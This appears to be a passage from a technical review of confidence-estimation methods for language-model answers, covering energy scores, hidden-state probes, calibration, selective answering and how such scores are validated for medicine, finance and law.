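To isolate the effect of the earlier layers, Xiao and colleagues compared EAGLE with the same score from the last layer alone. On trivia with Llama 3 8B, adding earlier layers cut ECE from 0.188 to 0.017. They report only ECE for this comparison, and the drop might have a simpler explanation. If earlier layers separate the ten digits less sharply, averaging in their logits flattens the distribution and pulls the mean towards the middle of the scale. For an overconfident model, this would lower ECE much as a higher temperature does, even if the score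 got no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Another of their tests suggests that the method works poorly for yes/no judgements. On the mathematics questions with Llama 3 8B, narrowing the scale from 0–9 to 0–1 lowered AUROC from 0.683 to 0.610. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave a higher AUROC of 0.675.

### What hidden states add on yes/no questions

Dey and colleagues tested the second claim on BoolQ, with the supporting passages included, and on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters answered each question by picking an option letter. Seven predictors then estimated whether that answer was right. P is the probability of the chosen option after rescaling the option probabilities to sum to one.

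| Predictor | Inputs | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | P | No change |
| Isotonic regression | P | Any curve that never falls as P rises |
| Platt scaling | P | An S-shaped curve that rises with P |
| Flexible predictor | P | A curve that may rise and fall |
| Choice scores, ridge | Probabilities of all the options, and which one the model chose | Regression with a penalty on large weights |
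| Choice scores, trees | The same | Decision trees |
| Rich predictor | The same, plus every entry of the middle and final hidden states | Regression with a penalty on large weights |

All the trained predictors learned from the same labelled questions, 4,393 for BoolQ and 2,126 for ARC. The decisive comparison is between the rich predictor and the better of the two that use choice scores, because only the rich predictor also uses hidden states. On BoolQ, adding hidden states clearly lowered the Brier score for two of the four models. For the other two, and for all four on ARC, the confidence interval for the change included zero. In a later test with Qwen 2.5 32B, both intervals also included zero.

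| Model and questions | Change in Brier score from adding hidden states | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, BoolQ | −0.0080 | −0.0124 to −0.0036 |
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | −0.0113 | −0.0170 to −0.0056 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, BoolQ | −0.0030 | −0.0064 to 0.0004 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, ARC | 0.0026 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |

The two clear improvements are modest. In the earlier example of 100 answers, separating the more reliable half from the less reliable half lowered the Brier score by about 0.026. However, an interval that includes zero does not prove that hidden states add nothing. The ARC test was also harder because its questions were more difficult than the ones the predictors learned from.

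For the 32B model, the published differences imply that the rich predictor's Brier score on BoolQ was about 0.0122 lower than that of the best predictor using P alone. The choice scores without hidden states achieved 0.0093 of that improvement, or about three quarters. Because the two options' probabilities sum to one, these scores contain little beyond P and which answer the model gave. Most of the rich predictor's advantage could therefore come from learning that one of the two answers is less reliable than the other, which doesn't require hidden states.

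For energy, the two clear improvements remain ambiguous. The rich predictor used both the final and middle hidden states, so the gain may not come from an intermediate layer. The choice scores also omit the level of the final logits, and therefore the final-layer energy, so some of what the hidden states added might be available from the final logits.

In another experiment, on made-up inventory-tracking problems, Dey and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of "Yes" when the model checked its own answer. They then added hidden states from a quarter of the way through the network, the middle and the end. This lowered the Brier score from 0.243 to 0.231 for Qwen 2.5 3B, but only from 0.2445 to 0.2438 for Llama 3.2 3B. Both models gave the same answers with and without hidden states, so the improvements came entirely from the confidence scores.

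### A stronger baseline shrinks the gain

The best evidence that an intermediate layer adds information about errors comes from questions about cybersecurity. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built a detector from nearly everything outside the network. Its five groups of inputs were the answer's identity, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation. For multiple-choice questions, those signals included the margins between the options, the entropy over the whole vocabulary and the agreement among repeated answers.

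They trained one classifier on each group and another to combine the five resulting scores. Then they added a sixth score from a classifier on hidden states and measured the change in AUROC. They fixed the layer in advance at 0.7 of the network's depth, which is layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. This avoids the inflated AUROC that comes from picking the best layer afterwards.

In the first task, the model had to write the catalogue number of a hacking technique or software weakness from its description. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that does not exist. The second task used multiple-choice questions.

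| Task and model | Output and prompt | Hidden states alone | Combined | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Catalogue numbers, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

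Hidden states alone detected errors better on the catalogue numbers, but they added less there. For Qwen, a classifier given only the number itself already had an AUROC of 0.983, and nearly all the information behind the hidden states' AUROC of 0.94 was redundant. A better readout raised the hidden states' own AUROC to 0.978, but the gain from adding them rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

The multiple-choice gains are more relevant to yes/no answers because the model picks one option in both tasks, but they depend on the baseline and the type of classifier. The text input was at first only the chosen option. Llama usually wrote an explanation too, and its gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 when Li and colleagues added the full response. Qwen mostly wrote a single letter, and its gain hardly changed, from 0.0289 to 0.0277. With a small neural network instead of logistic regression, Qwen's gain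 was 0.0045, with an interval that just included zero.

So an intermediate layer did add information about errors in multiple-choice answers. But the baseline did not include final-layer energy, and its generation signals depend only on probabilities and agreement among answers, so the level of the final-layer logits might account for some of the gain. Adding final-layer energy to the baseline would test this, and replacing the hidden-state score with the energy at layer 20 would test intermediate-layer energy itself.

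The baseline may also have been too weak. It represented the questions by weighted counts of words and letter sequences, which capture little of their meaning, whereas a hidden state may encode how difficult a question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) illustrates this problem in a study of models that run the same layers several times for each token. It used the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated an answer. A probe on hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for word counts from the same text and the prompt. But a language model fine-tuned to read the text did about as well as the probe. These figures are imprecise because there were only 45 wrong answers.

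The hidden states in that study still contained some signal when two answers to the same question were compared, so question difficulty cannot explain it. This check doesn't work for a model that answers yes/no questions with one token, because it gives only one answer per question. One could instead compare questions of similar difficulty, measured, for instance, by the share of other models that answer each one correctly.

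### Which depth is most informative

Trained probes tend to do best somewhat past the middle of the network. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained a linear probe at every layer of several open models to predict whether the next answer would be right, using 16 datasets. The most reliable layers were between halfway and three quarters of the way through the network. In Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, layer 17 was best on average, and accuracy declined gradually in the layers before and after it. Precision, the share of answers flagged as wrong that were wrong, dropped sharply in the last layers.

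This fits the earlier finding that error detectors for Qwen2.5-7B worked best at layers 16 to 18 of 28. It also shows that information about errors can be easier to read before the end of the network. On StrategyQA's yes/no questions, though, the probes' accuracy at each model's best layer was only 0.55 to 0.71, where guessing would give 0.5. Cohen and colleagues did not compare the probes with the answer probability.

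Methods that use the vocabulary head do better near the model's last layers. Xiao and colleagues tried every range of layers for EAGLE on school mathematics, and the last few layers gave the best ECE and AUROC for both models tested. For Llama 8B on the same kind of question, the best single layer for Chen and colleagues' "Yes" probability was layer 27 of 32.

| Readout | Training on labelled answers | Most informative depth |
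|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at each layer (Cohen and colleagues) | Yes | Half to three quarters |
| Attention over all layers (ProbPlug) | Yes | Most weight on the first six and last six of 36 layers |
| Probability of "Yes" (Chen and colleagues) | No | Layer 27 of 32 for one model and task |
| Logits of confidence digits (Xiao and colleagues) | No | Last few layers |

The difference between the linear probes and the vocabulary-head methods may arise because a probe learns its own direction at each layer, while the vocabulary head is trained on final hidden states. The head may therefore miss information in the middle layers that a probe can use. Energy depends on the head, so the finding that probes work best between half and three quarters of the depth is weak evidence that energy would do well there. Energy-guided decoding mostly selected the second-last layer instead.

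Another advantage of the probes over energy is that they can learn a different direction for each kind of question. Cohen and colleagues found that the directions for different datasets were often almost at right angles. A probe trained on one dataset usually performed close to chance on another, except among related datasets such as the three sets of mathematics problems. If signs of error lie in many different directions, a single fixed formula is unlikely to capture them all.

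One might also look for errors in how a prediction develops across layers, for example by flagging answers the model settles on late. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested this with the tuned lens on five models. For each question, they recorded the layer after which the top answer stopped changing and correlated that layer with whether the answer was wrong. A positive correlation means the model tended to settle later on its wrong answers.

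| BoolQ questions | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Vicuna 13B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral Nemo Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the passage | 0.061 | 0.159 | 0.058 | −0.168 | −0.083 |
| With the passage | 0.175 | 0.132 | 0.233 | 0.107 | −0.081 |

The correlations were weak across all datasets, with 80% below 0.3. Only four of the 85 were negative, three of them on BoolQ. Late commitment is therefore close to useless as a warning sign for yes/no answers, and for some models it is slightly associated with correct answers.

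Kim and colleagues also averaged the probability of the final answer at each layer over many questions, separately for right and wrong answers. The two curves rose abruptly at the same layers, and the one for wrong answers then stayed somewhat lower. So on average, the tuned lens showed no stage at which the models leaned away from their eventual wrong answers. Energy could still differ between right and wrong answers at some layer, since it can change while the probabilities stay the same.

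### Correctness or the model's own opinion

A probe trained on correctness labels may learn to detect whether the model would endorse an answer rather than whether the answer is correct. The two nearly coincide in the training data because a model's judgments of its own answers are usually right. They differ for overconfident errors, which are wrong answers that the model would endorse.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors several times each. Lu then used a separate prompt to have each model judge whether its answer was correct, and kept only clear judgements, where the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. In one example, the model answered that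 14 × 14 is 197 and then gave a probability of 0.86 that this was correct.

The hidden states came from the last token of the answer, before the model saw the request for a judgement. The simplest correctness readout is the mean hidden state of the right answers minus the mean of the wrong ones. A new answer gets a high score if its hidden state points in that direction. Lu computed this direction on one subject and applied it to the other, using only cases where correctness and the model's judgement disagreed. For all four models and both subjects, this readout tended to score wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers the model rejected. The probability of this ordering ranged from 0.567 to 0.874, where 0.5 means no preference.

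Lu then split the direction into two parts:

self-judgement direction = average of (endorsed − rejected), taken separately among right and wrong answers

correctness direction = average of (right − wrong), taken separately among endorsed and rejected answers

Each term in parentheses is a difference between two mean hidden states. On the other subject, the self-judgement direction predicted the model's judgement with an AUROC between 0.572 and 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.167 and 0.441, worse than chance in every case. Both directions gave similar results on MMLU and on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The two directions differed most clearly in the middle to late layers, roughly where trained probes do best.

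This is a serious problem for using hidden states to counter overconfidence. A readout that follows the model's opinion can improve AUROC on ordinary questions, where that opinion is mostly right, and still fail on the confident errors that matter most. However, Lu selected cases where the model's opinion conflicted with the correct answer and did not estimate how common they are. The study also used differences between means, which are cruder than trained probes, so a better readout might recover correctness. None of the study's scores is an energy, and nobody has tested whether energy follows correctness or the model's opinion when the two disagree.

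If hidden states mainly reveal the model's opinion, asking the model for that opinion may be easier. Dey and colleagues did this with Qwen 2.5 3B on 598 mathematics problems, running the model a second time to judge whether its answer was true or false. The second run took 0.04 seconds, while generating the answer took 11 seconds. After calibration, this judgement had a Brier score of 0.155, compared with 0.197 for the recalibrated probability of the original answer. The reduction of 0.042 is almost four times the largest gain from hidden states on BoolQ, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. In the tests of spilled energy, however, self-judgement was only slightly better than chance.

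A test of intermediate-layer energy should therefore include the model's judgement of its own answer as a baseline. It should also report AUROC for only the answers that the model judges correct. Because the model's judgement is the same for all of these answers, energy would have to use other information to separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

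## How are these readouts validated in medicine, finance and law?

Before a hospital, bank or law firm can act on a confidence score, it needs a rule for which answers to accept and evidence that the rule holds on new questions. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to provide that evidence for an energy score on yes/no answers in medicine, finance or law. The closest is a test in women's health that used a trained energy score to decide whether a system should attempt a question. Researchers have validated other readouts more thoroughly, mainly answer probabilities and probes on hidden states, and the same validation methods would work for energy scores.

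### From a score to a decision

An energy of −12.13 does not by itself indicate how likely an answer is to be right. To use energy scores for decisions, developers need three separate sets of questions with known answers. They use the first set to fit a function that converts scores to probabilities, the second to choose a threshold, and the third to measure the error rate above that threshold.

The usual map is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two constants, a and b:

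P(right) = σ(a × score + b)

Here σ is the logistic function. With a = −0.5 and b = −4, an energy of −12.13 becomes a probability of 0.89, and an energy of −4.13 becomes 0.13. The data determine the sign of a, which is useful because lower energy has been associated with wrong answers for some models and tasks.

Isotonic regression instead fits a step function with as many steps as the data support. It can follow any curve that only rises or only falls, but it overfits small samples more easily. In a medical probe study, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), Platt scaling cut the mean ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, while isotonic regression cut it only to 0.234.

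*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates learning a score, calibrating it and applying a threshold. Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order, so a developer who accepts the top 80% will accept the same ones with or without it. The scaling is needed when the threshold is based on costs. If a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as a review, accepting an answer is worthwhile only when its probability of being right exceeds 0.95.

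A threshold on energy has a further weakness, because the constant b can absorb an offset that is the same for every question but not one that varies between questions. Ordinary training does not constrain such offsets. In *ZeroPoint*, Marín (2026) makes this point about systems that reject an input when its lowest energy is above a threshold, and proposes adding an "empty answer", meaning that no option fits, with an energy of exactly zero for every input. The system then selects an option only if its energy is far enough below zero.

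Marín tested the idea on customer requests, where the system had to choose an option from a list or decline. With the energy level fixed at zero, the system separated requests that had a suitable option from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.861. A learned "none of these" class reached 0.859, and an ordinary softmax trained without unanswerable requests reached 0.711. Including unanswerable requests in the training data therefore mattered far more than fixing the energy level.

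### Accepting some answers and referring the rest

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. The table compares three ways of using a reviewer who corrects every error they see.

| Rule | Errors caught | Wrong among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Send 200 random answers to the reviewer | About 20 | About 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Send the 200 answers with the lowest confidence | 70 | 30 of 800 (3.75%) |

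This practice is called selective answering. Its two main measures are coverage, the share of answers accepted (here 80%), and selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong (here 3.75%). Most of the wrong answers were sent to the reviewer, but 130 of the 200 answers in the reviewer's queue were correct.

An overall error rate can hide a large difference between the error rates for "yes" and "no" answers. If the 800 accepted answers consist of 700 "no" with 10 errors and 100 "yes" with 20 errors, the overall error rate is still 3.75%, but one accepted "yes" in five is wrong. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) describes a related problem with clinical notes. A model that reports an error in every note, or in none, can get a high aggregate score without distinguishing correct notes from incorrect ones. Test sets that pair each correct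 note with a copy containing one wrong sentence reveal this failure.

Small samples also limit what a test can show. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 accepted answers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so an error-free test of that size can't rule out a rate near 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at the same confidence level would take about 3,000 accepted answers without an error. For the 30 errors in 800 above, the 95% interval runs from about 2.6% to 5.3%. These calculations apply to a threshold chosen beforehand on other data. A test that reports error rates for "yes" and "no" separately needs enough answers of each kind.

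### What automation requires of a score

The most complete account of these steps uses general questions. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, had a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, answer questions almost all from SQuAD, a dataset where each answer appears in a given passage. They trained a probe on the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the answer and compared it with scores that take less compute. The comparison used 10,705 held-out questions, 81% of which the model answered correctly.

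They split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

The parts are computed from answers grouped by confidence. The reliability error is the mean squared gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy. Resolution is the mean squared gap between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is high when the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy.

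In the earlier example of 100 answers, where half had a confidence of 0.99 and half 0.91, the Brier score of 0.171 equals the reliability error (0.037) minus the resolution (0.026) plus the uncertainty (0.16). Rescaling lowered the score by removing the reliability error. Rescaling can't change the resolution as long as the two groups still have different confidences.

The last column of the table shows why this split matters for automation. It gives the share of answers that a system could accept using each score while keeping 95% of the accepted answers correct.

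| Score | ECE | Reliability error | Resolution | AUROC | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final hidden state | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Classifier on the text alone (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.095 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 22.7% |
| Mean log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Same model asked to judge the answer | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
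| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0.0% |

The two prompted scores at the bottom look best by ECE, but they can hardly sort the answers because they cluster near the overall accuracy and take only 13 and 8 distinct values. The probe had a poor ECE because it was underconfident. Platt scaling fixed this, cutting its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006. Its Brier score fell from 0.16, no better than giving every answer the same confidence, to 0.09.

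AUROC isn't enough either. The text classifier and the token log-probability both had an AUROC of 0.80, but their coverage differed because coverage at a strict accuracy target depends only on the answers with the highest scores. A comparison of energy with answer probability should therefore include coverage at a fixed accuracy.

Alves and Vermeersch also checked whether choosing and testing the threshold on the same answers had made the results look better than they were. They chose it on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this for each of the ten parts. The probe still met its targets. A linear text classifier with a threshold set for 97% accuracy reached only 94.2%, so its error rate was nearly twice what was intended. The study does not guarantee an error rate for a finite sample, as risk control methods do.

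On six datasets not used to train the probe, its coverage at 95% accuracy fell from 62.1% to 20.7%, even with a new threshold chosen on their answers. The other scores had almost no coverage at that accuracy. These results come from one small model, and they don't show whether reading an earlier layer would work, because the probe reads the final layer.

### Confident errors in finance

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested whether a model's confident errors can be detected from an intermediate layer. Three open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B) read excerpts from company filings, reasoned step by step and calculated a figure such as a growth rate. Roughly 6,100 questions, written by financial analysts, came from the FinQA dataset. Another 1,138 came from TAT-QA, which has shorter questions about tables in annual reports.

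An answer counted as confident if eight further samples all gave the same number. On FinQA, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong. For Qwen, these errors made up 19% of all answers. The nearest equivalent to a confident error for a direct "yes" or "no" would be a wrong answer with a very high answer probability.

Wang trained a linear probe on hidden states averaged over the answer's tokens, at a depth fixed in advance at two thirds of the network. Wang compared the probe with three token log-probabilities, the model's own true/false judgement of its answer, and a trained combination of these four. The table gives the AUROC among confident FinQA answers only.

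| Model | Best single output score | Combined output scores | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe beat the best single output score by 0.13 to 0.15, and every confidence interval excluded zero. Its lead was clearest for wrong calculations and wrong signs, where the combined output scores reached at most 0.61. On TAT-QA the lead was smaller, and with only 44 to 74 confident errors per model, two of the three intervals included zero.

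A control experiment makes the FinQA result less impressive. In a pilot with 800 questions, the same kind of probe reached an AUROC of 0.625 on a randomly initialised copy of Qwen. Because that copy had learned nothing, the probe could only have used surface features of the text. Wang therefore compares the probes with a baseline of 0.63 instead of 0.5, which leaves an advantage of roughly 0.07 to 0.14.

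The output scores had no access to those surface features, so part of the probe's lead may come from recognising hard questions. The probe that read only the question and the filing, before the model wrote anything, already had most of the lead. Wang didn't test a detector that reads the text. In the earlier study of cybersecurity questions, adding more of the text to the baseline shrank the gain from hidden states for one of two models.

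Wang also simulated a review in which people check 20% of Qwen's answers. Selecting those answers by the probe's scores would find 45% of all errors, compared with 37% using the model's self-judgement and 20% using random selection. The difference was larger among confident errors, at 40% for the probe and 23% for self-judgement. With Llama, whose output scores were more informative, selecting by the probe found no more errors overall than selecting by the combined output scores.

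Qwen was wrong about 30% of the time, so by these figures around 21% of the unreviewed answers would still be wrong with the probe and 24% with self-judgement. The probe helps reviewers decide what to check first, but it doesn't make the remaining answers safe to use unchecked.

The evaluation kept all questions about one filing in the same part of the data, because splitting them between training and testing inflated AUROC by up to 0.03. Clinical and legal evaluations would likewise need to keep together all questions about one patient or contract. The probe had to be trained for each task. Training it on FinQA and testing it on TAT-QA, or the reverse, lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the output scores.

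### A benchmark across all three fields

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) cover medicine, finance and law in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* Their benchmark, RMCB, contains 347,496 answers with full reasoning from six open models of 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained confidence estimators on ten datasets, including medical, financial and legal ones, and tested them on six others. The test sets include 6,150 medical exam questions from MedMCQA, 1,138 financial questions from FinQA and 21,167 questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, many with yes/no answers.

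The estimators split each response into chunks of reasoning and predicted whether the final answer was right. The table shows averages over all models and test sets.

| Estimator | What it reads | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| YVCE | The confidence that the model states | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| PHSV | Hidden states, one chunk at a time | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| TLCC-CONV | Statistics of the logits in each chunk | 0.639 | 0.178 |
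| SFHS-Conv | Hidden states of all chunks | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| GNN-SB-GraphSAGE | Hidden states, linked in order | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| ETTIN | The text of the response | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| ETTIN-HGA | The text, divided into chunks | 0.670 | 0.148 |

The best estimators used the text and no hidden states. Replacing logit statistics with hidden states in the same type of network raised AUROC by only 0.014. Both results suggest that hidden states added little in these fields, at least when averaged over long reasoning. Even the best ranking was weak, with ETTIN flagging on average only 29% of the wrong answers.

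Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe their main finding as a persistent trade-off between ranking and calibration, because no estimator was best at both. Their averages support this only weakly, since ETTIN-HGA had the best ECE and was within 0.002 of the best AUROC, a difference much smaller than the variation between models. The trade-off may come partly from training. In preliminary runs, choosing settings for AUROC alone produced poor calibration, so they used a weighted sum of the two, 0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − ECE). A developer can avoid most of the trade-off by choosing the score with the best ranking and then calibrating it on separate data, as with Platt scaling of the probe in the automation study.

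Calibration also varied by field. On MedMCQA, nearly all the estimators produced flat curves, meaning that high-scoring answers were barely more likely to be correct than low-scoring ones. The main results do not separate yes/no questions from other questions, or high-confidence errors from low-confidence ones, so the large legal test set provides little evidence yet about overconfident yes/no answers.

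### Energy scores and yes/no questions in these fields

*Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Shankar, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests an energy score in women's health. The system answers questions from a collection of clinical guidelines, and it first uses the energy score to check whether a question falls within that collection. A separate text encoder turns the question into a vector, and a small trained network computes the energy from that vector, without using the answering model's logits or hidden states.

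During training, the network learned to give in-scope questions lower energy than out-of-scope ones. The hardest out-of-scope questions were altered copies of real ones, such as a question with "uterus" changed to "prostate". Energy reached an AUROC of 0.961 on these hard questions, compared with about 0.95 for a softmax classifier that used the same vectors. Energy had no advantage on easy out-of-scope questions, where a simple comparison with the nearest known questions was almost perfect. The energy and softmax versions had different training objectives, so the small gain on hard questions may not come from energy itself.

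Marín notes that the published description defines no reference level for this energy. This is less of a problem here than with ordinary logits, because the training objective compares energies between different questions, so an offset that varied from question to question would change the loss. The loss leaves only a constant shared by all questions undetermined, and choosing the threshold on validation data accounts for that constant. Shankar and colleagues set their thresholds this way before testing, but they measured whether a question was in scope, not whether the answer was right.

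Studies of yes/no questions in medicine have used other scores:

- *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering* (2024) included PubMedQA, whose questions about research papers take yes, no or maybe, and tested entropy and self-verification with Llama 2.
- *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) used the softmax of the "yes" and "no" logits, and the margin between them, as an extra signal for questions about medical images.
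- *TrialJev* (2026) screened patients for clinical trials by comparing the logits of two letters that stood for "eligible" and "excluded". It also swapped the letters to check for a bias towards one of them.

Two-answer energy would be easy to compute from the logits in the last two studies, but there is reason to doubt that it would help in the trial-screening model. That model's training objective depended only on the difference between the two logits, and any information that two-answer energy adds to this difference comes from their midpoint.

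*Uncertainty-Driven Expert Control* (2025) gives a more encouraging hint. When a fine-tuned model answered yes/no questions about radiology images, the entropy of the answer had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.889 for the probability of the chosen label. The two scores would rank answers identically if "yes" and "no" were the only possible tokens, so the difference must come from probability on other tokens or from other positions in the answer. Full-vocabulary energy also reflects the other tokens, so entropy should be one of its baselines.

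In law, *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) comes closest to a yes/no task. It had models judge whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, using 2,091 contract-statement pairs from 123 contracts. It measured uncertainty with average and maximum negative log-probabilities. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) used 1,000 legal cases to compare a rule for automating some predictions with a baseline that used no language model. Neither study used energy. Ma and colleagues tested Semantic Energy only on general question sets, and there appears to be no test of energy on yes/no questions in finance.

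### Questions without a right answer on the list

A validation set normally has a right answer for every question, but a patient's record may not contain enough information to answer yes or no. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, 2026) tested this with 12 models and 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images. They replaced the right option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell sharply, but none of the uncertainty scores changed much, so a threshold set on normal questions would have missed most of the new errors.

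On the original questions, the probability of the chosen option's token was among the best of eight scores for 11 of the 12 models, ahead of methods that need ten samples. But its AUROC was at most 0.72, and its ECE exceeded 0.5 for both models built for medicine. It is the obvious baseline for energy scores in medicine. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, an earlier test on 2,487 exam questions, also suggests this baseline. Its models stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong, but their token probabilities were above 80% significantly more often when they were right.

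*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 500 MedMCQA questions and counts confident errors separately. Its measure is the share of all answers that are wrong and have a confidence above a chosen threshold. For example, if 60 of 1,000 answers are wrong with high confidence, the rate is 6%. If 800 of the 1,000 answers are confident, a user who sees only those faces an error rate of 7.5%. Studies should report both rates.

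Recent models differ widely in how often they give a confident answer when no correct option is available. Marín gave several models support tickets after removing the correct queue from the list of options. GPT-6.1 Sol chose a wrong queue with at least 90% stated confidence in 66% of these cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 0.7%. A threshold validated on one model therefore needs a new test before it is used on another, and the test should include questions that the available information cannot settle.

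### How far the validation goes

The table compares the main studies on three points that affect how much a hospital, bank or law firm could rely on them.

| Study | Source of the labels | Confident errors examined separately | Simple baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, finance | Dataset answers, matched by a program | Yes | Token probabilities and self-judgement, but no text classifier |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues, all three fields | Text matching, or GPT-5-nano for open answers | No | Stated confidence, logit statistics and text classifiers |
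| Alves and Vermeersch, general questions | Overlap with reference answers | No, but coverage at strict accuracy targets | Token probabilities, self-judgement and text classifiers |
| Shankar and colleagues, women's health | Whether the question came from the guidelines | Not applicable | Softmax classifier and nearest neighbours |
| Fazla and colleagues, medical images | Dataset answers | No | Token probabilities and agreement among samples |
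| Tahermazandarani and colleagues, medical exams | Exam answers | Yes | Stated confidence and option probabilities |

Practitioners did not judge individual model answers in any of these studies. Clinicians checked some of the guideline questions in the women's health study, and analysts wrote the questions in FinQA, but software or another language model graded the answers. This grading is adequate for comparing scores, but less so for certifying a low error rate. Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of the labels in the finance study are wrong. With that many wrong labels, nobody could tell whether a measured error rate of 3.75% reflects the model's mistakes or the grader's.

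Exam questions also have an agreed answer, while specialists may disagree about whether a particular patient needs a scan or whether a contract clause permits termination. Where disagreement is possible, at least two specialists should label each answer independently, without seeing the model's confidence.

None of the six studies tested a score in everyday use. Wang's review budgets and the coverage figures from Alves and Vermeersch were calculated from stored answers, assuming that reviewers never make mistakes. Real reviewers might check an answer less carefully when a high score appears beside it, and the mix of questions may change after launch. Khanmohammadi and colleagues advise against using any of their scores to approve answers automatically.

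A first test could run the system alongside normal work without acting on its answers. Specialists would label all the answers the system would have referred, plus a random sample of those it would have accepted. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people keep reviewing some high-confidence answers after launch, since otherwise nobody would notice the confident errors.

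## What do new kinds of data and specialised vocabulary do to these scores?

A confidence score tuned on one kind of question often works worse on another kind, a change that researchers call a distribution shift. After a shift, the score may stop ranking right answers above wrong ones, it may still rank them but need a new threshold, or it may work better at a different layer. Studies of probes and answer probabilities have found all three problems. These studies did not measure energy, but its formula suggests that the threshold would be the part most likely to fail.

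### Ranking, threshold or layer

Suppose a developer accepts any answer with an energy below −16.5, because this threshold worked on general questions. The table shows what could happen to two right and two wrong answers in a new field.

| Questions | Energies of right answers | Energies of wrong answers | AUROC | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | −20, −18 | −15, −13 | 1 | Both right answers |
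| New field, all energies 4 higher | −16, −14 | −11, −9 | 1 | None |
| New field, all energies 4 lower | −24, −22 | −19, −17 | 1 | All four |
| New field, order mixed up | −20, −14 | −17, −15 | 0.5 | One right, one wrong |

When all the energies shift together, energy still ranks the answers perfectly, so a new threshold would solve the problem. In the last row, no threshold accepts both right answers without also accepting both wrong ones. Energy from another layer might separate right from wrong if errors have become easier to detect there.

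A developer needs labelled questions from the new field to tell these problems apart. If AUROC at the old layer is unchanged but the error rate among accepted answers has changed, the threshold is wrong. If AUROC has dropped at the old layer but not at another one, the layer is wrong. The second check requires energies from every layer, and a system that stores only one score per answer will not have them.

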